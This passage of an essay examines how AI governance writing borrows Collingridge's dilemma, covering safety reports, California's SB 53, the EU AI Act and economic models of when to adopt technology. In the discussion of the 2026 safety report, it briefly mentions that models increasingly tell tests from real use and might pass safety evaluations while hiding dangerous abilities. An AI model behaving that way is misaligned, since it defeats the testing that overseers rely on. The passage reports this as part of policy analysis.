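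Eguiluz and colleagues, who use the dilemma to defend the European Union's AI Act, cite Liebert and Schmidt for the point that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. They say he advocated proactive governance that adapts to new evidence, but they leave out about half of his answer, which was to choose technologies that are easy to change.

An adaptable law can shorten the response time without lowering the control cost. Under such a law, a regulator might discover within weeks that a hospital's AI system for reading scans was missing tumours, and order the hospital to stop using it. If the hospital had let most of its radiologists go, it could obey only by leaving patients without scans. Keeping enough radiologists would have made the order easier to carry out, but the hospital would have had to pay them while the system seemed to be working.

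Some of the measures Eguiluz and colleagues discuss concern the technology and the people around it. The Act requires competent people to oversee high-risk systems, and Eguiluz and colleagues describe this oversight as including the ability to interrupt or override a system. They also mention proposals to judge how reversible an interference with someone's rights would be. They don't connect any of this with Collingridge, even though reversibility was central to his theory.

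Its historical examples fit the dilemma less well. Congress tightened American drug law in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies around the world. In 1959, each airline departure in the United States or Canada carried a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash. The paper puts the chance of a fatal accident in the United States or the European Union in recent years at 1 in 29 million, and credits regulation with much of the improvement. In both cases, governments successfully controlled a well-established industry and helped it by doing so, which weakens the paper's warning that regulation often comes too late to alter a technology. Airlines had strong reasons to accept safer planes, though, and would have fought much harder against a rule that people should fly less.

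*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) relies more on the prediction horn. It studies "regulatory markets", in which a government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire private regulators to show that they meet them. The paper refers to the "double-blind problem" of the Collingridge dilemma, which is almost certainly a slip for "double bind", a choice in which both options are bad. It cites Worthington (1982), a two-page review of Collingridge's book in the *American Political Science Review*, but not the book itself.

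The slip doesn't affect the argument, which rests on a model of companies racing in pairs to develop a powerful AI system. A company that skips safety work goes *s* times as fast, but with probability *r* it causes a disaster and earns nothing. A simplified version leaves out the regulator and the direct cost of safety work, and sets the prize at 1 per unit of time for a company that wins at the safe speed. Two safe companies have an equal chance of winning, so each expects ½. Two unsafe companies each expect *s*(1 − *r*)/2. Both being safe is therefore better for them if

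*s*(1 − *r*) < 1, or *r* > 1 − 1/*s*

If only one company is safe, it loses the race and gets nothing, while its rival expects *s*(1 − *r*). A company that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe expects ¼ from being safe and ¾*s*(1 − *r*) from skipping safety work. It will choose to be safe only if

3*s*(1 − *r*) < 1, or *r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

Suppose skipping safety work makes a company one and a half times as fast. The first threshold is then a 33 per cent risk of disaster and the second is 78 per cent. Between the two, both companies skip safety work even though they would be better off if neither did, so a regulator who changes their behaviour benefits them both. Below 33 per cent, enforcing safety only slows them down, which Bova and colleagues call over-regulation. These thresholds are based only on the companies' gains and losses, and harm to the public would justify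 regulating at a lower risk.

The dilemma matters here because nobody knows *r* or *s* while the technology is young. Bova and colleagues therefore compare policies across a wide range of values instead of choosing a policy based on a single estimate. They find that paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe companies works badly. Companies behave safely when they see that a regulator is capable, so the regulator catches nobody and earns nothing for its skill. It works better to pay regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have detected. In the model, regulatory markets with these incentives strike a better balance between reducing risk and avoiding over-regulation than direct government regulation does.

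This partly resembles Collingridge's advice, since it looks for a policy that does tolerably well even if the forecast is wrong. But he would have called it a decision under uncertainty, not ignorance, because the model can't include a harm that nobody has thought of. Bova and colleagues also define the control horn more narrowly than he did. They expect that once AI is entrenched, it will be hard to influence who controls the market for it. This leaves out hospitals and other users who have come to depend on AI.

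### Arguments for better foresight

*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Ali, 2026) treats the dilemma as part of the pacing problem and proposes four checkpoints for developers of frontier AI. Developers first forecast what could go wrong and track how accurate their forecasts are. They then have to justify the system's purpose to an independent board. At the third checkpoint, an automatic rule stops the release if the system breaches a critical safety limit. The last checkpoint continues after release, when developers monitor the system and can quickly return to an earlier version.

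Amin and colleagues cite Collingridge's book and Genus and Stirling's review, but they use the review only for the dilemma and for how systems become too entrenched to recall. Collingridge would have found the last checkpoint much more useful than the first, which he would have distrusted if developers treated its forecasts as a reason to stop looking for surprises.

How well the last checkpoint works depends on a choice developers make before release. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can replace it with the previous version. Once people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall every copy. Amin and colleagues observe that taking files down does not recover modified copies that no one is monitoring. Publishing the weights may still be worthwhile, for example because it lets outside researchers study the model,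 but the developer loses the easiest way to correct a mistake. A hosted model also gradually becomes harder to correct as customers design their work around it.

*The Science Fiction Science Method* proposes to improve foresight through experiments that put people into simulations of a future technology and record what they do. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected more than 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Earlier studies had found that people wanted cars to save as many lives as possible when they answered as citizens, but preferred cars that would protect their passengers when they answered as buyers. Legislators could learn about that conflict before anyone had bought such a car.

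The paper cites a remark that a good science fiction story should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam". Its method is better suited to studying how one person reacts to a simulated car than to predicting traffic jams, which depend on how many people buy cars, where they live and what roads governments build. The paper acknowledges that self-driving cars' effects on land use and commuting are hard to study this way, that participants may not behave like real users, and that the imagined future may never arrive. Collingridge's examples from the history of the car, such as air pollution and changes in social life, were mostly effects of many people driving for many years.

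### Was the borrowing a rare success?

The table compares eleven texts on AI or existential risk that name the dilemma. They are only a sample, so they cannot show how common each use is. The fourth column records only what each text says about Collingridge's answer where it discusses the dilemma.

| Text | States both horns? | Source given | Mentions his answer? | What the dilemma adds to the argument |
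|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethical Assurance* | Only the first; the second is about tracing harm | 1980 book | No | A label |
| *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* | Only the second clearly | Stahl | No | Support for early action by developers |
| Clarke and Whittlestone | Yes | 1980 book | No | A label for one cause of the pacing problem |
| Schiffer | Yes | The book, dated 1982 | No | A reason to be alert early |
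| Bova and colleagues | Yes | Worthington's review of the book | No | A reason to compare policies under uncertainty |
| Grey and Segerie | Yes | None | No | A label |
| Eguiluz and colleagues | Yes | 1980 book; Liebert and Schmidt | In part | A reason for early but adaptable law |
| Rost | Yes | 1980 book | No | A reason to prepare now |
| Carvão and colleagues | Yes | 1980 book | No | A label |
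| Amin and colleagues | Yes | 1980 book; Genus and Stirling | No | A reason for forecasts and checks before release |
| Chesterman | Yes | 1980 book | No | A label for Maas's question of when to act |

Nine of the eleven texts state both horns of the dilemma, and eight cite *The social control of technology*, but only Eguiluz and colleagues mention that Collingridge had an answer. Genus and Stirling found much the same neglect in writing on responsible innovation. Collingridge's answer, which was to prefer reversible, corrigible and flexible decisions, is not hard to find. An online bibliography's entry for the book has an AI-generated abstract that includes both the dilemma and this answer.

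People in AI safety and governance mostly recognise the dilemma and describe it correctly, but there is much less evidence that it leads them to conclusions they would otherwise have missed. Five of the texts use it as a label and would lose little without it. The recommendations to be alert early and to prepare now could be justified by simply comparing the downsides of the options, and *Radical Optionality* argues for preparation from the same choice between acting too early and too late. Bova and colleagues probably come closest to reaching a new conclusion through the dilemma, because it is their reason for comparing policies across a range of risks, although an economist who had never heard of Collingridge might have done the same.

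Writers on AI have also borrowed the idea of "normal accidents", which the sociologist Charles Perrow introduced in a 1984 book. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that small failures combine in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Paul Scharre, an expert on military technology, applied the theory to autonomous weapons in 2016, and Maas applied it to AI more broadly in 2018.

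Perrow's diagnosis suggests a remedy because it identifies something people can change. Grey and Segerie mention that trading firms adopted fast algorithms before markets had adequate circuit breakers, the rules that halt trading after a sharp fall, and that this contributed to sudden crashes. A reader of Perrow would see that the algorithms were reacting to one another faster than people could intervene, and that a pause would loosen this coupling. Collingridge's dilemma, by contrast, can be summed up in a sentence without hinting at his remedy, so a writer can quote him accurately and still omit the part that would help someone choose between two technologies.

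AI safety writers have borrowed Perrow's theory of technology as well as Collingridge's. It is hard to say whether such borrowings are rare, because the theories that AI writers tried and dropped have left few traces. The dilemma is certainly well known among people who write about AI, but most of them use it to describe a problem they already had in mind.

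## The same problem in AI reports and laws

Governments and their advisers have also worked on the question of when to act on AI, usually without mentioning Collingridge. The International AI Safety Reports call it the "evidence dilemma". The reports began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the project, and about 30 countries nominate experts to advise on it. The reports contain no policy recommendations.

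### The evidence dilemma

AI sometimes improves quickly and unexpectedly, while research on its effects takes time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) concludes that policymakers will often have to decide before scientists have much evidence. If policymakers act at once, their measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". If they wait, a sudden leap in capabilities could catch society unprepared, or make the risk impossible to reduce.

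Bengio argues that the faster a risk emerges, the harder it is to manage by reacting and the more valuable preparation becomes. Cheating with AI, for example, went from negligible to widespread within a year. A university that waited for a good study would have marked several rounds of essays without its findings.

The first report was already out of date when it appeared. It covered evidence available up to 5 December 2024. Between then and its publication in January, OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3, including a breakthrough in abstract reasoning that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note to tell readers that AI had gained capabilities since the experts assessed its risks.

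The second report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), explains more fully why the evidence comes late. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in use. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warm, and the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The errors included unsafe medical advice and support for conspiracy theories, yet the models scored about as well as before on standard tests. Developers also keep private much of what they know about their training data and internal tests, so outsiders lack evidence that already exists.

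Both reports describe a partial solution, which is to decide in advance what evidence will trigger what action. Under such an "if-then commitment", a developer might promise tighter security and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. In 2025 several developers went further and added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that their models had this ability. They risked fairly little by acting on thin evidence, since a developer can remove a safeguard that proves unnecessary. But these commitments only work if the tests detect the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous model might pass the tests and never trigger the promised action.

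In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) argues that, because of the evidence dilemma, public bodies should revise their rules on a fixed cycle, such as every three or six months. Xavier also wants them to classify each use of AI partly by how reversible its errors would be, and to review their dependence on suppliers. Xavier does not cite Collingridge, but the last two proposals are closer to Collingridge's than anything in the safety reports' statements of the evidence dilemma.

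### How the evidence dilemma differs from Collingridge's

Neither safety report cites Collingridge where it sets out the evidence dilemma. The 2025 report gives no source for it, although the previous paragraph, on governance falling behind technology, cites the doctoral thesis of Matthijs Maas, who does use Collingridge. The 2026 report cites three works there, including one on complexity theory and one by David Guston on anticipatory governance, an approach closely related to responsible innovation. Maas was also among the informal reviewers. The idea may have reached the reports from Collingridge through other writers, or the reports' own writers may have developed it independently.

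| | Collingridge, 1980 | Safety report, 2025 | Safety report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people lack early on | Enough knowledge of the social harm to justify control | A large body of scientific evidence | Evidence on risks, which is slow to emerge and hard to assess |
| The trouble with acting early | Nobody can foresee what needs changing | Measures may be ineffective or unnecessary | Ineffective measures may become entrenched |
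| The trouble with acting late | Control has become costly and slow | Society may be unprepared, or mitigation impossible | Society may be exposed to serious harm |
| Why time makes things worse | Other technologies, firms and habits have adjusted | Capabilities and risks may leap | Capabilities grow faster than evidence |

Collingridge and the AI safety reports both describe a lack of knowledge at the early stage, but the missing knowledge is of different kinds. Collingridge meant that people could not foresee the effects of a young technology. The safety reports mostly deal with risks that experts can already name, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Bengio points out that a risk may already have emerged without anyone being sure of it. Some of the missing evidence is in company files, which a government can ask for, whereas an official in 1908 could not have learned about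 leaded petrol by demanding documents from a car maker.

Waiting alone does not produce the rest of the evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which the 2026 report cites, notes that scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and that the prediction led people to look for it. The paper argues that policymakers should help produce evidence about AI and ask what biases shape the evidence they already have. The history of lead supports this argument, since for decades hardly anyone outside the industry studied lead's effects.

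The two dilemmas differ much more on the dangers of waiting. In the evidence dilemma, harm occurs before society has a response ready, whereas in Collingridge's, people may have a good response but be unable to afford it. Britain in 1979 knew how to make petrol without lead, and the problem was not sudden. Emergency plans and trained staff help a society deal with surprises, but they would have done little for Britain, where cars and refineries all depended on the additive.

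The 2026 report's summary of the dilemma says that interventions may become entrenched. Dean Ball had the same reasonable worry about early rules. But a policymaker who reads only that summary will learn that rules can be hard to undo, and not that AI can also be hard to undo.

Other parts of the reports do describe AI becoming hard to change. Bengio warns that essential services could come to depend on a few AI companies, which might take greater risks if they expected governments to rescue them. Bengio and colleagues note that fixing a widely used model after deployment disrupts the organisations that use it, and that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. These passages describe the control horn of Collingridge's dilemma, but the reports do not connect them with the choice between acting early and waiting.

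*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, which Bengio and colleagues also cite, gives a reason to lean towards acting early. The burdens of early measures, such as extra safeguards after a worrying test, tend to add up steadily, while the harm from delay can multiply. This argument is persuasive for self-reinforcing harms, such as the spread of a computer worm. It is less persuasive when harm grows in proportion to use, because the right time to act then depends on how fast people are learning.

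### California buys information

California had to choose between acting and waiting in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most capable AI models. Newsom then asked three experts to lead a study of what the state should do instead. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., June 2025), responds to the shortage of evidence in two ways.

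Bommasani and colleagues would let legislators rely on simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other technologies as well as on observed harm. In medicine, policymakers often wait for randomised trials, but the science of testing AI is too immature for that standard. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules designed to produce the knowledge that later rules will need. Their examples include disclosure by developers, independent evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

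Bommasani and colleagues also argue that early choices about both technology and governance create lasting path dependencies, a problem the evidence dilemma leaves out. Their example is the early internet. They propose assessing risks early and designing safety in, which works for risks the assessors think of. For other risks they propose incident reporting because, they say, even perfect safety policies would not prevent every harm. This is monitoring in Collingridge's sense, although finding a mistake does not make it easier to undo.

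Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as writing parts of the expert report into law. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using at least 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) adds that the state must set up channels to receive incident reports and catastrophic risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act also consists mainly of transparency duties.

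A duty of this kind can buy information, keep open the power to act later, or restrict development now.

| Duty | What it mainly does |
|---|---|
| SB 53: publish and follow a safety framework, updated every year | Buys information; restricts a developer only as far as its own framework does |
| SB 53: publish a report before releasing a model | Buys information |
| SB 53: report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | Buys information |
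| SB 53: assess catastrophic risks | Buys information |
| SB 53: do not punish certain staff who disclose catastrophic risks | Buys information |
| SB 53: plan a public computing cluster (a duty of the state) | Could help keep the power to act, if it gives the public sector expertise of its own |
| RAISE Act: publish a safety and security protocol | Buys information |

Collingridge held that avoiding a technology's harms requires both knowledge of them and the ability to change the technology. Almost everything in these laws serves the first condition. The closest they come to preserving the ability to change the technology is California's requirement that a developer's framework cover how it protects its model weights from theft.

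Fisher Phillips notes that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, has no "kill switch" requirement, no fixed testing regime and no strict liability. Of the measures California dropped, the kill switch was the closest to Collingridge's advice, because it would have required developers to keep the ability to shut a model down. Developers could have shut down only the copies they controlled, and even that would have been hard once customers depended on the model. Still, it was the one duty that would have helped someone stop a mistake, whereas the duties California kept help officials discover one.

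### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, an essay of April 2026, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock turn this preference for information into a general strategy. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear. The argument rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, with effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, will arrive within ten years.
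2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what its benefits and risks will be, or how best to handle them.
3. Because it will have military as well as civilian uses, governments will inevitably have to oversee it to some degree.
4. Building the capacity to do so takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

The second and fourth assumptions are close to the two horns of Collingridge's dilemma, except that the slow and costly task is building an institution. Winter and Bullock warn that governments that wait until the dangers are plain to do this work will probably be too late for a measured response.

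The first group of proposed measures would get information to governments. Developers would publish some facts about their models and report more sensitive ones confidentially, and independent auditors would check both. Whistleblowers would be protected even when the danger they disclosed broke no law, a protection SB 53 largely lacks. Governments would also test models themselves and share the results with allies. A second group would help governments use what they learn, mainly by hiring experts at competitive pay, with a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies. The proposals also include better security for model weights and legal definitions that an agency can update.

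SB 1047 shows why the definitions matter. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which seemed sensible in the summer of 2024. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model. The final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the $100 million threshold would have required a new statute. SB 53's threshold for training compute may have a similar weakness, because developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, without adding to the training total.

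The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would spend so much on it. They think a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being useless would still be worth the money. By that reasoning, a $1 billion programme with a 5 per cent chance of helping pays off if the help is worth more than $20 billion. When the stakes are another industrial revolution, nearly any programme passes this test, so a government cannot use it to decide which to fund first. The calculation also leaves out any damage a failed programme might do. Winter and Bullock do recognise that some interventions backfire, and they treat harm to innovation as the one downside that should hold governments back.

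### Against leaving it to the market, and against precaution

Supporters of permissionless innovation would leave AI mostly to existing law and voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock have some sympathy with this view and blame overregulation of nuclear power for many deaths from air pollution. But they point out that hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes about as important to armies as those weapons are, they argue, governments will step in whatever anyone thinks of regulation, and an unprepared government will probably do it badly. Winter and Bullock suspect that people who reject all preparation do not really believe AI will become that powerful.

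They also argue that the strict precautionary principle doesn't account for the harm regulation can do. In a more careful version of the principle, even a small chance of human extinction outweighs any ordinary benefit. They answer that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that authoritarian states would keep developing AI if democracies held back. Since nobody can determine scientifically whether the benefits outweigh the risks, they fall back on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long term.

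That rule does little to answer Collingridge. The car may well have done more good than harm, but lead in petrol damaged children for decades, and a society that could have corrected it sooner would have had the same benefits with less harm. In a note, Winter and Bullock themselves credit government action for some of technology's benefits and give CFCs as the example.

They are also sceptical of governments that try to write detailed rules in advance. For example, Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, but the personal computer soon made it mostly irrelevant. They acknowledge that their own first assumption is also a forecast. It is a modest one, because their measures depend only on transformative AI being a real possibility, without specifying what it will look like.

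### Whose options?

Winter and Bullock never mention Collingridge, but like him they favor preparing to respond to problems over trying to predict them. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI from a budget bill. Winter and Bullock opposed the moratorium partly because Congress passes so few laws, only 27 in 2023, that it would probably not have reversed the moratorium or replaced it. If states remain free to legislate, Congress can still override them later. Winter and Bullock are comparing the two choices by how easily each could be undone, without guessing which state laws will turn out well, which is very close to how Collingridge thought people should judge flexibility.

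Radical optionality keeps open a government's choice of rules, whereas Collingridge wanted society to keep its choice of technologies. Reporting and audits make mistakes easier to find, and expert staff and adaptable rules shorten the response time. Hardly any of these measures lower the control cost, which depends on how much customers rely on a system. The main exception is security for model weights, because a developer can delay or withdraw a dangerous model only if nobody else has a copy.

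Giving a government more options can leave everyone else with fewer. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers off their list because of this danger. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which they believe officials used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company over a contract negotiation. Collingridge wanted people with little say over technology to have more, and expertise inside government does not automatically give them that say.

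A more serious difficulty is that AI can become entrenched while governments are still preparing. An agency that spends five years hiring excellent staff may end up like the regulator of the hospital that had let its radiologists go. It would have the evidence and the legal power to order a system shut off, but nobody would be left to do the work the system had taken over. In Arthur's model, too, changing course gets harder as the leading technology pulls ahead, however much a regulator learns in the meantime.

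Winter and Bullock answer objections about overzealous regulators, democratic legitimacy, abuse of power and private governance, but not this one. Their case against stricter rules comes closest to a reply. They say that early rules are likely to be wrong and hard to change, and that the strictest proposals, such as a treaty banning frontier AI development, have no realistic chance of passing soon. People who want such limits can therefore support capacity-building now and keep campaigning. They also say that if transformative AI is close and serious dangers to the public are appearing, substantive regulation could become politically inevitable.

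The point about campaigning is sound if legislators do not treat a transparency law as a reason to do nothing else. The possibility of a strong political response later is less reassuring. Evidence against leaded petrol eventually led to strong rules, but only after the industry and its customer base had grown for decades. If an AI company has customers in every hospital and ministry, it will have more allies against a strict rule than it has today.

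Their own proposals suggest a better reply than the one they give. They favour if-then rules, and the condition that triggers such a rule need not be a dangerous capability. For example, once a third of a country's hospitals depended on the same model, a rule could require those hospitals to keep a tested alternative. The rule would restrict nobody while the technology was little used, but would take effect before dependence became complete. It would also cost the hospitals money, which Winter and Bullock might count as a burden on innovation.

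### The AI Act needs correcting

The European Union legislated early, and its AI Act has already needed several corrections. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended use and set strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A model that can write poems, screen job applicants and debug software has no single intended use, so the legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models before they passed the Act in 2024. They had run into the prediction problem in Collingridge's dilemma, but while the text was still fairly easy to change.

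Some early choices have proved harder to change. Winter and Bullock credit the Act with sophisticated ways of updating its annexes and procedures, but its central definitions are fixed in the statute. One of these applies the general-purpose rules to models rather than companies. As a result, a firm that modifies an existing model often cannot tell whether it has made a new one with a full set of duties, which is much the mistake Ball feared.

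The largest correction so far is the Digital Omnibus, an amending law. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), reported that it took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, the first of which had been due six days later. Duties for systems used for purposes such as hiring were delayed by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and duties for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys were delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028.

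Eguiluz and colleagues had defended the Act as a law that could adapt, and the postponement partly supports their view. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Imposing a duty that nobody knows how to meet is a mistake, and legislators corrected it in about eight months, whereas the original Act took more than three years. The same amendment also tightened the law by banning apps that generate fake nude images of real people.

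Industry and governments worried about growth also appear to have applied pressure. Mario Draghi's review of European competitiveness had urged the EU to focus on closing its innovation gap with the United States and China. Nobody had shown that hiring or credit-scoring systems were safer than legislators once thought. A narrower correction would have delayed only the duties that depended on the missing standards. Instead, employers and banks have sixteen more months to build these systems into their routines, as Eguiluz and colleagues feared, which will give them more reason to ask for another delay.

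The postponement therefore seems to reflect both the law's flexibility and the power of interest groups. The EU can evidently change its law quickly, but it has done so most readily where few powerful groups objected. Companies wanted the delay, and hardly anyone was willing to defend the nudification apps. It would be harder to tighten a rule against a large industry used to a lighter one, and the EU has not yet had to do that with the Act. The next evidence will come in December 2027. If the standards are ready by then and legislators postpone the duties again, it will be difficult to attribute the second delay to the timetable.

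## When it pays to wait: models of timing

Economists have modelled the choice between acting early and waiting since the 1970s, and recently applied such models to AI. In most of these models, the best choice depends on where knowledge of a technology's harm comes from and how much is lost by giving the technology up.

### Option value

Whoever takes an irreversible step loses the chance to use what they learn afterwards, a loss that is easy to overlook. Option value is the value of delaying such a step until one knows more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied the idea to developing natural land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, applied it to a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

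Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk. For example, a planner who keeps a forest can still build a road there later, but one who cuts it down for the road can't restore it after learning that it was worth more.

Economists often call this quasi-option value, because "option value" already had another meaning in environmental economics. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a kind of tax on going ahead, which a large enough immediate benefit can still outweigh.

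### A two-period example

A constructed example shows how much the value of waiting depends on the source of knowledge. A technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. It has a 30 per cent chance of also causing harm of 40 in each period of use. A society that has adopted it can withdraw it before the second period at a cost of *K*. The example ignores interest.

On average, a period of use is worth 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −2, so a society that could never learn more should not adopt the technology.

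Suppose that time alone reveals whether the technology is harmful, for example because scientists can study it in a laboratory. A society that waits gets nothing in the first period and adopts in the second only if the technology is harmless, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. A society that adopts now expects −2 in the first period. In the second it has a 70 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 30 per cent chance of having to pay *K*, so the total is

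−2 + 7 − 0.3*K* = 5 − 0.3*K*

Waiting is better even if withdrawal is free.

Now suppose that people can learn about the harm only by using the technology. A society that waits learns nothing by the second period, so it still won't adopt, and waiting is worth 0. Adopting now is still worth 5 − 0.3*K*, which is positive if *K* is below about 16.7. If *K* is higher, the society should never adopt, so it will never learn whether the technology is harmful.

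| Source of knowledge | Value of waiting | Value of adopting now | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −4 | Never adopt |
| Time | 7 | 5 − 0.3*K* | Wait |
| Use only | 0 | 5 − 0.3*K* | Adopt now if *K* is below about 16.7, otherwise never |

These formulas hold for *K* up to 30. Above that, a society would rather keep a harmful technology for another period, at a net loss of 30, than withdraw it.

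Option value can reverse a decision when the technology looks good on average. If the chance of harm is 20 per cent, a period of use is worth 2 on average. A planner who ignores learning will compare 4 for adopting now with 2 for adopting a period later, and adopt now. But if time reveals whether the technology is harmful and nobody can withdraw it once adopted, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the planner can adopt only if it proves harmless. The option value is 8 − 2 = 6, which is enough to make waiting the better choice.

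The example also shows when it is worth paying to follow Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct. If the chance of harm is 30 per cent and the society can learn only by using the technology, cutting *K* from 24 to 10 turns a technology it should not adopt into one worth 2, so it should pay up to 2 for the change. If the society learns just by letting time pass, it will wait whatever *K* is, so lowering *K* is worth nothing.

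Fisher and Hanemann had already separated these two kinds of learning. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without anyone clearing the land. Fisher and Hanemann thought research was usually the way to learn about environmental harm. If they were right, the case for waiting is strong for many environmental decisions, but it may not be as strong for AI.

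### If knowledge comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that a planner can learn about a new technology's risks just by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random date that doesn't depend on how many sectors have switched, so each year without one makes the planner more confident that none is coming. When a disaster arrives, some of the sectors that switched cannot go back.

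While the outcome is unknown, a planner should switch a sector only if

yearly gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not go back. The loss is the present value of everything the sector would lose if it could not go back.

In their illustration, *μ* starts at 20 per cent, *λ* is 5 per cent and *η* is one half. After 20 quiet years, *μ* falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 to about 3 per cent. The planner allows adoption in the least harmful sectors first, then in the others at an increasing rate. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

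Acemoglu and Lensman explain that a more capable technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage when people misuse it, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the discount rate. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, being stuck in the most harmful sector from the start would cost about 336 times the sector's initial yearly output if the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and 2,050 times if it improves by 3.8 per cent. The second figure is so large because the planner's 4 per cent discount rate barely offsets damage growing at 3.8 per cent. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the second figure would be about 367. The general case for gradual adoption is therefore much more robust than the figure of 60 years, which they offer only as a simple example.

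Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms switch to the new technology too early, because they ignore some of the harm they do to others. Firms may also switch in the wrong order. Social media companies, for example, might profit from AI-generated disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax on the technology would slow everyone down without correcting the order. They suggest keeping the most harmful sectors out until the risk has fallen, and compare this with the European Union's list of high-risk uses.

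### If knowledge comes from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that the case for delay depends on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning. In Gans's two-period model, people can discover the harm only by using AI, and the chance of discovering it equals the rate of adoption. If a tenth of the economy adopts a harmful system, the chance of discovering the harm is one in ten.

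Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which knowledge arrives regardless of adoption. A planner is optimistic if they would adopt even without the prospect of learning more, and pessimistic otherwise.

| How people learn | If adoption is reversible, the prospect of learning leads to | If adoption is irreversible, it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster adoption | Slower adoption by an optimist, faster by a pessimist |
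| In the lab | No change | Slower adoption by an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The pessimistic planner adopts faster as an experiment, which makes sense only if good news could change the planner's mind. A planner who is nearly certain of harm won't adopt in any case.

Gans thinks laboratories work well for drugs and building materials but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A trial might show that students lose motivation when AI can write their essays, but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years. A social media algorithm might seem harmless at first but change behaviour later. The 2026 AI safety report describes an "evaluation gap" between tests and real use, which supports this view.

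Testing before release can be a third source of knowledge. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) propose that a regulator first decide whether to release an algorithm at once or test it in a controlled setting. If the regulator chooses to test, it then uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the algorithm. They find that taxes alone can't achieve the best outcome, partly because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator doesn't know what each one believes.

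In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for a general audience, Gans recommends small experiments instead of a pause, so that people find the harm while they can still limit it. In his model, this advice holds only if adoption is hard to reverse. If adoption is easy to reverse, a planner who wants to learn should adopt fully, because wider use reveals the harm sooner.

### Speed limits and safety research

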